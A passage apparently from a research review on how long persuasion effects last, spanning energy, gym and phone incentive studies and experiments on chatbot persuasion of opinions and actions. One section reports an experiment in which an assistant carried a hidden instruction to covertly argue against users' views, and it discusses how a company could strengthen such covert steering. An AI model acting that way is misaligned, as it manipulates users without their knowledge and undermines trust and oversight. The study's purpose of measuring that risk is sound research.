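Each effect in the table is the difference from the control group. For electricity, the immediate effect is the average from the start of the second year until the reports stopped, and the later effect is the average over the whole follow-up.

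| Programme | Effect while it ran | Follow-up after it ended | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reports, upper Midwest | 0.85 kWh a day saved | 27 months | 0.59 kWh | 0.69 |
| Energy reports, Northwest | 0.64 kWh a day saved | 30 months | 0.58 kWh | 0.92 |
| Energy reports, Southwest | 0.84 kWh a day saved | 33 months | 0.63 kWh | 0.75 |
| Gym payments, students | 1.2 more visits a week | 7 to 13 weeks | 0.59 visits | 0.49 |
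| Gym payments, employees | 18 points more likely to visit in a week | About 2 months | 3 points | 0.17 |
| Payments to use phones less | 56 fewer minutes a day | First 3 weeks | 19 minutes | 0.34 |
| Payments to use phones less | 56 fewer minutes a day | Next 3 weeks | 12 minutes | 0.21 |

The very high shares for electricity depend on the comparison. At two sites, savings kept growing among households that still received reports. Compared with the savings of those households over the same period, households that had stopped receiving reports kept 62% to 67% of the effect. By either measure, much of the saving remained. The savings were small, at 2% to 3% of a home's electricity, and they shrank by about 10% to 20% a year after the reports stopped. Utilities had usually assumed that the savings would vanish at once. According to Allcott and Rogers, estimates based on this assumption left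 out more than half of the electricity that the programmes had saved by the end of the study.

In the phone experiment, the effect dropped sharply as soon as the payments ended and then declined more slowly, as the habit model predicts. If it fell from 19 to 12 minutes at a constant percentage rate, it was halving about every four and a half weeks. The experiment also shows that habits can weaken as well as form, since the payments worked by getting people to repeat an action less often.

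By contrast, the students' gym visits fell when the requirement ended but then stayed level for as long as Charness and Gneezy measured them. In the longer of the two studies, weekly visits dropped by 0.01 with each passing week, which was not statistically significant. At that rate the gain would have taken over two years to disappear, but the measurements stopped with the academic year, so nobody knows how many of the new gym-goers came back after the summer.

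Later experiments with gym payments have found less persistence. Royer and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Dan Acland and Matthew Levy, who also paid students for a month. Attendance rose by the same 1.2 visits a week during the programme, but only 0.26 of those visits remained afterwards, or about 22% of the gain. Among the employees Royer and colleagues studied, about 20% of the gain remained when measured in visits. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review of workplace schemes, found inconsistent results at follow-up. Keeping half of the effect is therefore towards the optimistic end for a month of gym payments.

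### The gym megastudy

In 2021 a large team of researchers published a "megastudy" that tested 53 four-week programmes at once on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. All the programmes combined planning, text reminders and rewards worth a few cents or dollars, and most added something else, such as information about how much other people exercise. According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, the researchers tracked visits for ten weeks after the programmes ended.

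During the four weeks, 24 of the 53 programmes raised attendance by a statistically significant 9% to 27%. The best paid people about ten cents extra for returning after a missed workout, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

The study found no detectable lasting effect for 92% of the programmes. This is good evidence against large lasting effects, but the study couldn't distinguish a small lasting effect from none. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each programme had only about 1,000 participants on average. With groups of that size, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 visits a week, and even the best programme added only 0.40 while it was running. If that programme had kept a fifth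 of its effect, as the payments to employees did, the study would almost certainly have missed the remaining 0.08 visits.

The four apparent successes are uncertain too. At the usual threshold for significance, two or three programmes out of 53 would pass by chance even if none had any lasting effect. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) warn in *A guide to megastudies* that the programme that comes top in a large field has usually had some luck as well as a real effect, so its measured effect during the programme is probably too high. This makes any later effect look like a smaller share of the immediate one than it really is. A company that tests dozens of versions of a chatbot and keeps the best has the same problem.

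### Repetition and the response to each prompt

Repetition was associated with persistence in both the energy and the gym experiments. Charness and Gneezy tested this link most directly. They required some students to visit the gym only once, which was enough to find the building and learn how it worked. Those students' later attendance rose little or no more than the control group's, while students who had to go eight times kept up a clear gain. Learning where the gym was therefore cannot explain the effect. In the second study, all the groups received the same pay, so the extra money cannot explain it either.

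The electricity data show how an effect can become more durable. At one site with daily meter readings, households cut their use within days of each of the first few reports. The cuts peaked after about ten days and then began to fade. Among homes on quarterly reports, the extra saving from an early report was shrinking fast enough to disappear in just over three months, but the next report always came before then. When reports stopped after two years, the savings faded four to eight times more slowly than they had between the early reports.

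Allcott and Rogers explain this with two processes. Each report draws households' attention to energy for a week or two. Meanwhile, households gradually build up longer-lasting habits, such as turning off lights, or equipment, such as efficient bulbs. The theory that the reports simply provide information fits less well, because people who had learned a better way to use electricity would have no obvious reason to abandon it within weeks.

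After the first four reports, the immediate response to each new one was less than a fifth of what it had been, but the total saving was still growing. A company that measured only what people did in the week after each report would have wrongly concluded that the reports were wearing off. The novelty account fits the weaker reaction to each report but not the continued growth in the saving. Similarly, a walking coach's reminders may add fewer steps each month because people already walk without them.

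Households that continued to receive the reports still saved 50% to 60% more than those whose reports stopped. At one site, the utility cut the reports to two a year for the continuing group, and savings began to shrink, but only slightly. This suggests that a programme could start with frequent prompts and then reduce them, although every household in that group switched to the new schedule at the same time, so something else may have contributed to the result.

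### Habits or purchases

The effects of persuasion can last without anyone forming a habit. For example, a household that buys an efficient refrigerator saves electricity for years. Allcott and Rogers looked for such purchases in the records of rebate schemes for appliances and insulation. The reports did lead slightly more households to join the schemes, but at the site with the clearest figures this accounted for less than 2% of the saving. The records don't include small purchases such as light bulbs, so the rest of the saving could come from a mixture of habits and minor equipment.

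A later analysis suggests that equipment matters more than those records imply. *Do the Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2017) used 38 experiments with home energy reports to examine what happened to energy savings after the original residents moved out. Residents should take their habits with them but leave most of the equipment behind, and a substantial part of the saving stayed with the house. This makes it harder to use the energy reports as evidence for habit. It also suggests another way a chatbot could have a lasting effect. An assistant that persuades someone to buy a bicycle or cancel a subscription may change what she does for years after a single conversation.

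Gym attendance is similarly hard to interpret. Psychologists measure habit by how automatic an action feels or how quickly people respond to a cue. Entrance records contain neither measure, so *From Occasional to Steady* (2025), an observational study of a large Turkish gym chain, uses continued attendance as a proxy for habit. A student who keeps going may do so automatically, or because she has made a friend there or discovered that she likes swimming.

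### New gym-goers and existing ones

Charness and Gneezy found that the whole gain came from students who had been going less than once a week. Their attendance rose by 0.98 visits a week in the first study and 1.20 in the second. Attendance fell by 0.07 and 0.20 visits a week among students who already went regularly.

The fall among regular attenders could be a sign of crowding out. In the second study, regular attenders in the control group went slightly more often over the same period, while those who had to make eight visits went less. But only 11 regular attenders had to make eight visits, and the difference is at most marginally significant. Crowding out is also impossible to detect in people who never went to the gym, since their attendance cannot fall below zero. The gym studies therefore give little support to the resistance account, but they are a weak test of it. Being paid to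 exercise also feels quite different from receiving the needy farewells that made people more inclined to leave an app in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

Payments alone produced a similar pattern among the employees. Existing members of the company gym showed no lasting gain. Among non-members, the share who visited in a given week was still 3 to 4 percentage points above the control group's over the rest of the year, about a quarter of the original effect. This gap hardly shrank between the second month and the twelfth.

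That flat line is hard to reconcile with the simple habit model, in which everyone keeps some of the gain and gradually loses it. It fits better with a threshold model, in which a few people become gym-goers and stay that way while most return to their old routine. The student data also fit a threshold. In the second study, 49 of the students who had to make eight visits had not attended regularly before, and 26 of them became regulars. A persistence ratio of 0.5 can mean that everyone keeps half the gain or that half the people keep all of it. The difference matters a lot to a company deciding whom to keep prompting.

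Newcomers don't always benefit more. The review of workplace schemes describes one that paid $10 a visit for eight weeks. At follow-up, weekly gym use among existing members was 9.3 percentage points above the control group's, compared with 3.6 points among non-members. A longer programme may help occasional gym-goers settle into a routine, but one result is not enough to establish this.

### Commitment and self-control

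In the employee study, the group offered a commitment contract was 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to visit in a given week during the two months when contracts were available. This was 45% of the effect during the payments. It does not show what happens after incentives are withdrawn, because people could still lose money by staying at home.

Weeks 14 to 52 are a better test because no payments or contracts were in force. Attendance in this group was still about 25% higher than in the control group. Since roughly a fifth of the control group attended in a given week, the gain was about 5 percentage points, or a quarter of the original effect. The group that had received only payments no longer showed a statistically significant difference overall. *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports that the group with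 the offer still went noticeably more often after 12 or 18 months. The published version of the study, *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2015), detected a difference several years later.

Only 12% of people offered a contract signed one. The averages also include those who didn't sign, so the effect on those who did must have been large. Royer and colleagues estimate that the contract raised signers' chance of visiting in a given week by around 50 percentage points while it lasted, which is plausible for a contract that requires a visit at least every fortnight.

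The result fits the self-control account, in which people know what they want to do and need help to do it. But people who already exercised often were at least as likely to sign as those who rarely did, which is odd if the contract remedies weak self-control. The experiment also doesn't show why the effect lasted. The contract may have taught people to set rules for themselves, or it may have kept them exercising for twelve weeks instead of four, long enough for a habit to form. The researchers would have needed another group, paid for all twelve weeks, to tell these explanations apart.

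The phone experiment also gave some people an app feature that let them set daily limits on their own use. They were not paid to set limits, yet the feature reduced their use by about 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. From these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. If that is roughly right, much of what a platform counts as engagement is use that people would cut if they had an easy way to do it. The feature remained available throughout, so this part of the experiment does not show what happens after it is removed.

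### Comparisons that are too confounded to settle

The programmes differ in more than length, so comparing them cannot show that two years of prompting produces lasting change while a month does not. The energy reports continued longest and had the largest lasting effect, but turning off a light takes much less time than going to the gym, and only the households could make part of the effect last by buying equipment. Even within the energy study, nobody randomly assigned some homes to stop after one report and others after two years. Allcott and Rogers compared early and later decay in the same programme, and recommend an experiment that randomises the stopping date.

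How often to send prompts is also unclear. Some homes were assigned monthly reports and others quarterly ones, partly at random, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether one group's savings faded faster than the other's.

Charness and Gneezy's students may have kept more of their gain than Royer's employees for many reasons. The students had to reach a target of eight visits, whereas the employees earned money for each visit. The two groups also differed in age, free time and length of follow-up. Age is a less convincing explanation, because Acland and Levy's students kept about as small a share of their gain as the employees did. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because the eight-visit groups in Charness and Gneezy's two studies had only 40 and 60 people.

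Almost all the gym and phone results also come from paying people, and the elaboration likelihood model barely covers payments. A payment can get someone to the gym without changing her mind about exercise, and she may still not go even if a good argument persuades her. None of these experiments varied how carefully people thought about the reasons for acting, so they don't show whether a persuasive conversation can have a lasting effect without the repetition that seems to have mattered in the gym.

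## Attitudes weeks and months after a persuasive conversation

Experiments with persuasive chatbots come closer to isolating the effect of an argument. Participants usually have one conversation of about ten minutes, and nobody pays them to change their minds, so neither repetition nor money can explain any effect that remains months later. Most of these experiments measure opinions, though, so they can show whether a change of opinion lasts but not whether people act on it.

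### The standard experiment

Most of the studies follow the same steps, which Hackenburg and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments on political persuasion:

1. British adults rate their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Chance assigns each person either to a chatbot that argues for the position or to a control group.
3. People in the first group talk with the chatbot for up to ten exchanges. They could stop after two without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or nine minutes.
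4. Everyone rates the position again.
5. A month later, the researchers contact people again and ask for another rating.

The persistence ratio is therefore the difference between the groups at step 5 divided by the difference at step 4. Accounting for the first rating makes both estimates more precise, because people's initial opinions differ from one another much more than a conversation changes them.

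Testing whether an effect is still present doesn't show whether it has shrunk, because an effect can be statistically significant at two points in time and still have halved between them. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests for each separately. Its main analysis compares each intervention with a neutral condition, immediately and again after two weeks. Another analysis, of 444 people, examines how the difference between each intervention and the neutral condition changed over those two weeks.

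### Follow-ups from two weeks to 18 weeks

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which prompted much of the later work. A GPT-4 chatbot argued with Americans about a conspiracy theory they said they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was no weaker two months later.

Changes in political opinion have generally proved less durable. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. These estimates cover only people who answered both surveys.

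Elections are a harder test of whether persuasion lasts, because the campaigns keep trying to persuade voters after the chatbot conversation ends. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk for about eight minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They contacted the participants again more than a month later and concluded that slightly more than a third of the effect had persisted.

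This figure measures how well each person's immediate change of opinion predicted their change a month later, so it is not a persistence ratio as defined here. Each additional 10 points of movement towards a candidate after the conversation was associated with about 3.4 additional points at follow-up. This approach can detect effects that a simpler comparison of groups would miss. In the researchers' simulations, a version of it found a lasting effect 71% of the time, compared with 41% for the group comparison. But it attributes all the movement during those eight minutes to the chatbot. Someone who merely gave a more considered answer the second time, and repeated it a month later, would be counted as lastingly persuaded. Lin and colleagues think such cases are unlikely to matter much, since so little time passed between the first two ratings.

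Comparing the groups directly gives a persistence ratio of 0.26 for candidate preference, and the remaining effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two methods differ more on voting intentions. Measured by individual changes, 50% of the effect on intending to vote for Harris lasted, as did 63% of the effect on intending to vote for Trump. In the direct comparison, the Harris effect went from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97 at follow-up, and the Trump effect went from 2.22 to 0.04. Each follow-up estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so both results are compatible with a wide range of decay rates. About 16% of the participants did not return for the follow-up. If their opinions reverted completely, the main estimate for candidate preference would fall from 34% to 25%.

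In the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed people for up to 18 weeks. First, 632 Americans rated the idea of letting people buy and sell kidneys on a nine-point scale. Most then exchanged a few messages with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalising the trade. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own position.

After 18 weeks, the people who had talked with the chatbot were still 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, while the control group's ratings had fallen by 0.04 points. The gap of 0.36 points between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the same was true at seven weeks. Sheen presents the chatbot group's change, which is statistically significant, as evidence of persistence, but the relevant comparison is between the two groups.

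Immediately after the conversation, the chatbot group had gained about 0.57 points, so more than half of the gain may have remained. By week 18 only 350 people were still answering, about 85 of them in the control group, which is too small a sample to tell whether the gain had fully persisted or disappeared.

Sheen also reports that stories were the only kind of argument that still worked after seven weeks, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect of stories was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), the effect of arguments about the general good was just short of significance (p = 0.08), and a test across all the groups found no sign that they had changed differently.

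Two studies with shorter follow-ups found no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked with both a persuasive and a neutral chatbot. The researchers scored how far each person's moral judgements moved in the direction the persuasive chatbot was designed to push them. The difference between the two chatbots was 0.107 at first and 0.128 two weeks later, but the sample is too small to conclude that the effect grew.

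*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, the study with the ratio of 1.02, had 400 participants. It detected no decay over the two weeks, but its margin of error is wide enough that up to about half of the effect could have been lost.

The longest series of measurements on the same people comes from the side test in which Velez and colleagues had a chatbot praise social media. They told the chatbot to stop praising it after about a week, but the participants went on using the chatbot. The effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in the first three weeks, was between 0.06 and 0.08 in four surveys over the following weeks, and was 0.03 after about nine weeks, by which time it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but the test is one of the few cases in which people kept using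 a product after the persuasion stopped.

Whether a change in attitude lasts also depends on what people hear afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. An opinion can therefore last in an experiment, where few people later hear the other side, but be much less durable in a campaign.

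### Ten months after talking with an AI or an expert

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In its first three studies, people discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, debaters who reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers.

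Ordinary members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters shifted it by 8.3. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, their figure rose to 9.7. The AI systems averaged about 13 points. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they could supply. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

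In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people, or about 69%, answered. For most of them, the conversation had taken place about ten months earlier. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect after a median of ten months | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
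| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The effects of both the AI and the human persuaders had mostly faded. The AI's effect was still detectable, but its lead over the humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. It's hard to say whether the AI also kept a larger share of its initial effect, because the later estimates are uncertain. The AI may have kept anywhere from about 3% to 26%, and the humans from none to about 26%.

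The remaining 1.9 points help to answer an old objection to persuasion experiments, that people tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. This is less likely to explain an answer given ten months after the conversation than one given a minute after it. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom in how they analysed it, but they used the same statistical models they had registered for the original studies.

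The data don't show the AI's effect fading faster than the humans', although the elaboration likelihood model gives a reason to expect this. According to the model, opinions last longer when people have thought them through, and a rapid stream of claims leaves little time for that. But nobody measured how carefully people had thought about the arguments, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the AI's effect faded somewhat faster.

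### Why the results do not form one decay curve

The table shows why it would be a mistake to plot all these figures on one graph to estimate how fast AI persuasion fades.

| Subject of the conversation | Time to follow-up | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | 1.20 |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 1.02 |
| British political issues | 1 month | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| American presidential candidates | More than 1 month | 0.26 |
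| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 1 |
| Effects of social media | About 9 weeks | 0.16 |
| Legal kidney markets | 18 weeks | About 0.6, very uncertain |
| British policies, AI persuader | About 10 months | 0.14 |
| British policies, human persuader | About 10 months | 0.05 |

At around two months, the ratio of the remaining effect to the initial effect is about 1 for conspiracy theories and 0.16 for social media, so time alone doesn't determine how much remains.

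Even the results of the two large British projects don't fit a constant rate of decay. In the earlier project, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. At that rate, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but in the later project 14% did. Perhaps opinions fall back quickly in the first weeks and more slowly after that, as people forget the details but keep a general impression. There is some support for this pattern in the social media figures. But the two projects also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the mismatch.

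The one-month estimate is for GPT-4o, while the ten-month estimate averages over several models, most of them newer. The later project also let people come back for several conversations on different policies, which may have attracted participants unusually interested in politics.

Across the table, the subject of the conversation probably matters most to whether a change in attitude lasts. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may have no reason to believe it again, and may never hear the theory defended. But a voter who warms to a presidential candidate in September will see advertisements against that candidate until November. Intellectual humility differs from both because people are describing themselves rather than judging a policy.

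The studies also measure different things. Lin and colleagues compared two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, which makes the initial effect larger than a comparison with a neutral chatbot would. The social media experiment took its first measurement in a weekly survey rather than right after a conversation, so some of the effect may already have faded. Sheen's control group spent several minutes writing about the same subject, which may have strengthened their views.

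Each ratio describes only the people who returned for the follow-up survey. Estimating how the effect fades over time would require giving participants the same conversation, with the same model and on the same subject, then surveying each person once after a randomly assigned interval. Repeated surveys can remind people of their earlier answers.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these participants had a conversation because researchers asked them to. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and paid those who joined to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the assistant, chance divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next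 eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already talking about something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose this topic because it fits into many everyday conversations and few Americans have firm views on it.

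The assistant still had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This brought the share to 60% by the end, but the assistant had mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. These mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

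The covert group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. Weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign of a gradual build-up.

Neither figure measures how long an effect lasts. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

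Part of the tenfold gap could also be due to fading, because people gave their opinions within minutes of the open conversation, whereas many of the covert conversations had taken place weeks earlier. In line with this, the covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up the subject within the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had such a conversation within the last week. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers grouped people afterwards by what they happened to talk about. Even 0.099 is less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

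### Adjusting for people the persuasion never reached

The intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 averages over people whom the persuasion did and did not reach. If the hidden instruction had no effect on the people it did not reach, then:

average effect = share reached × effect on the people reached

Assignment raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on them is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07.

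This calculation requires random assignment to groups, which the study used, and two further assumptions. The first is that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. This would be false if some people changed their opinions because a neutral mention of basic income made them think about it, or because the assistant's bias irritated them. If such influences also pushed people towards the assistant's side, 0.07 would be too high.

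The second assumption is that the instruction never stopped anyone from having a persuasive conversation they would have had with the ordinary assistant. This seems safe, because the ordinary assistant argued the relevant side to only about 1% of its users. The result is an average over people who had one such conversation and people who had several, and it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 0.14.

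The scarcity of opportunities explains only part of the small effect. The adjusted figure is about a fifth of the roughly 0.36 expected if scarcity explained all of it, so the covert conversations were also less persuasive in themselves. That is plausible when a chatbot slips two sentences about basic income into advice on a household budget.

More exposure didn't obviously increase the effect either. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted opportunities.

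### What covert persuasion did to engagement

The hidden instruction had no clear effect on how much people used the assistant. The covert group sent an average of four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, but the true difference could be anything from 14 fewer to 6 more. People in this group were less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each measure, or roughly 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them, although they trusted it about as much as the other participants did.

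Payment may explain why the discontent didn't appear in the message counts. Participants received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so mildly annoyed users had a good reason to stay. Some of them might have left an ordinary product, but we can't tell from the experiment how many. The differences in willingness are small and only just statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

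Open persuasion was far more noticeable. Participants who had the open conversation rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chat about autumn. To get larger effects, a company would have to argue more often or more forcefully, and this result suggests its users would notice.

### Do laboratory studies overstate real influence?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world, where evidence of it is missing even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues more mildly that the ability is real but may be harder to turn into influence. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly questioned whether people would sustain long, demanding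 political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence for this view, because it measured both kinds of persuasion in the same population and on the same subject. They also cite Anthropic's figures on how rarely the opportunity arises. In the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

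If one voter in ten had a conversation like those in the ten-month study, the average shift across all voters would be roughly 1.3 points right after the conversations and 0.2 points ten months later, compared with an immediate shift of 12.9 points among those who had the conversation.

Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and guided it only with a written instruction. A determined company could train a model to persuade, which raised the effect in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, or steer the model's web searches towards sources that support its position. The company could also work on many issues at once, though that would give outside auditors more chances to catch it. But Velez and colleagues also made their task easier by choosing a subject on which opinions are weakly held and adding features that led people towards it. A covert effort would probably achieve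 less on abortion or immigration.

In a yes-or-no vote, the covert effect of about 1 percentage point would change the margin by 2 points, which could decide a close election. But the estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the evidence that votes would change at all is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted slightly. The effect would also have to last until polling day, and Velez and colleagues cancelled the part of the experiment that would have tested whether it lasts.

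The reply that use is growing seems stronger, because the scarcity of opportunities reflects how people use chatbots in 2026, which could change. Campaigns also don't need to wait for voters to bring up politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These conversations are openly political from the start, so they resemble the laboratory studies more than the covert experiment. It is unclear whether enough people reply for long enough to be persuaded. A campaign could also send its messages in the last days before a vote, so that an effect that fades within weeks would still be near full strength when people vote.

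The absence of visible effects in real elections is weak evidence, because an election has no control group and a shift of 1 point would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of the rest of the campaign. The field experiment justifies scepticism that a company could change many minds with a few hidden lines of instruction. It gives much less reason to dismiss repeated, open persuasion by a chatbot that people choose to talk to, since none of these studies measured the cumulative effect of several such conversations on the same subject over months.

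## Actions taken after a single conversation, then and later

Campaigners, charities and health services care about opinions mainly because people may act on them. But people often fail to do what they intend to do, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran estimated its size in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, a 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments. In each, researchers strengthened a randomly chosen group's intention to do something, then checked whether that group did it more than a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had clearly changed intentions, so the 0.66 is probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that the best programme in the gym megastudy probably looked better than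 it was.

Experiments on AI conversations measure action in several ways, which provide different evidence about lasting change. A single act can have lasting consequences even if the influence behind it fades. For example, a charity keeps a donation even if the donor never thinks about it again. A repeated act, such as spending less time on a phone every day, continues only if something keeps the person doing it. Many studies instead ask people what they did, and their answers can change even when their behaviour doesn't.

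### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues studied a single act, signing a petition, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total. They ran the first in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. A chatbot tried to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare, without revealing that this was its aim. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. People could then go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and sign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

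The table shows the increase in how often or how much people acted, compared with a control group that had talked with an AI about a neutral subject.

| Action | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 percentage points | 19.7 percentage points |
| Choosing the organisation over another use of money set aside for charity | 11.3 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |
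| Donating part of their own bonus | 4.9% of the bonus, or 8 pence | Not measured |
| Clicking a button up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks | Not measured |

The largest effects were on acts that required almost nothing of people. The effect on clicking, which was tedious, was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when one petition about child poverty was excluded. The effects are measured in different units, so the table doesn't prove that persuasion weakens as an action becomes more demanding, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who signs a petition would also change her diet.

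The researchers measured all these actions in the same session and did not contact people again. A signature stays on a petition, so it can matter even if the conversation has no lasting influence on the person. The signatories also agreed to receive emails, so the organisation can keep prompting them. But without the conversation, some of them might have come across the petition later and signed it anyway, and the researchers would still count any such signature as a full gain.

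### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably gain more signatures. The first experiment tested 15 versions, combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means the two effects are unrelated and 1 means they rise in perfect step. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

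Fifteen and eight chatbot versions are very few for estimating a correlation, however many people took part. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Chance errors in each version's measured effects also tend to pull a correlation towards zero. The results therefore don't rule out a moderately strong link. The correlations also compare chatbot versions, not individuals. People who support a cause may well be much more likely to sign, even if the version that raises support most isn't the one that gains most signatures.

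Direct comparisons of instructions give better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. But the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight for gaining signatures.

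The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the chatbot combine all the others, and it raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and giving them facts about the issue raised it by 16.2. All eight strategies raised signing, and their effects on signing varied much less than their effects on opinions.

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among those who did. They suggest that information changes minds, while action often requires mobilising people who already agree.

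Two people might rate their support for a petition from 1 to 7. One starts at 2, hears some surprising facts and moves to 4, which is a large change but not enough for her to sign. The other starts at 6 and keeps the same rating, but signs because the chatbot has given her a reason to do it now. The chatbot's effect would show up in a survey of opinions only for the first person, and in a count of signatures only for the second. Supporters have less room to move up the scale, which could by itself produce part of this pattern, but the researchers checked and concluded that it did not explain the result.

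The distinction also affects what has to last for people to act later. An opponent who changes her mind must still hold her new opinion next year to act on it then. A supporter will probably keep the opinion she already had, but she may need another prompt before she acts again.

### Donating once, then deciding again

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a rare test of whether people repeat an action that an AI persuaded them to take. In its fourth study, 2,888 people had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

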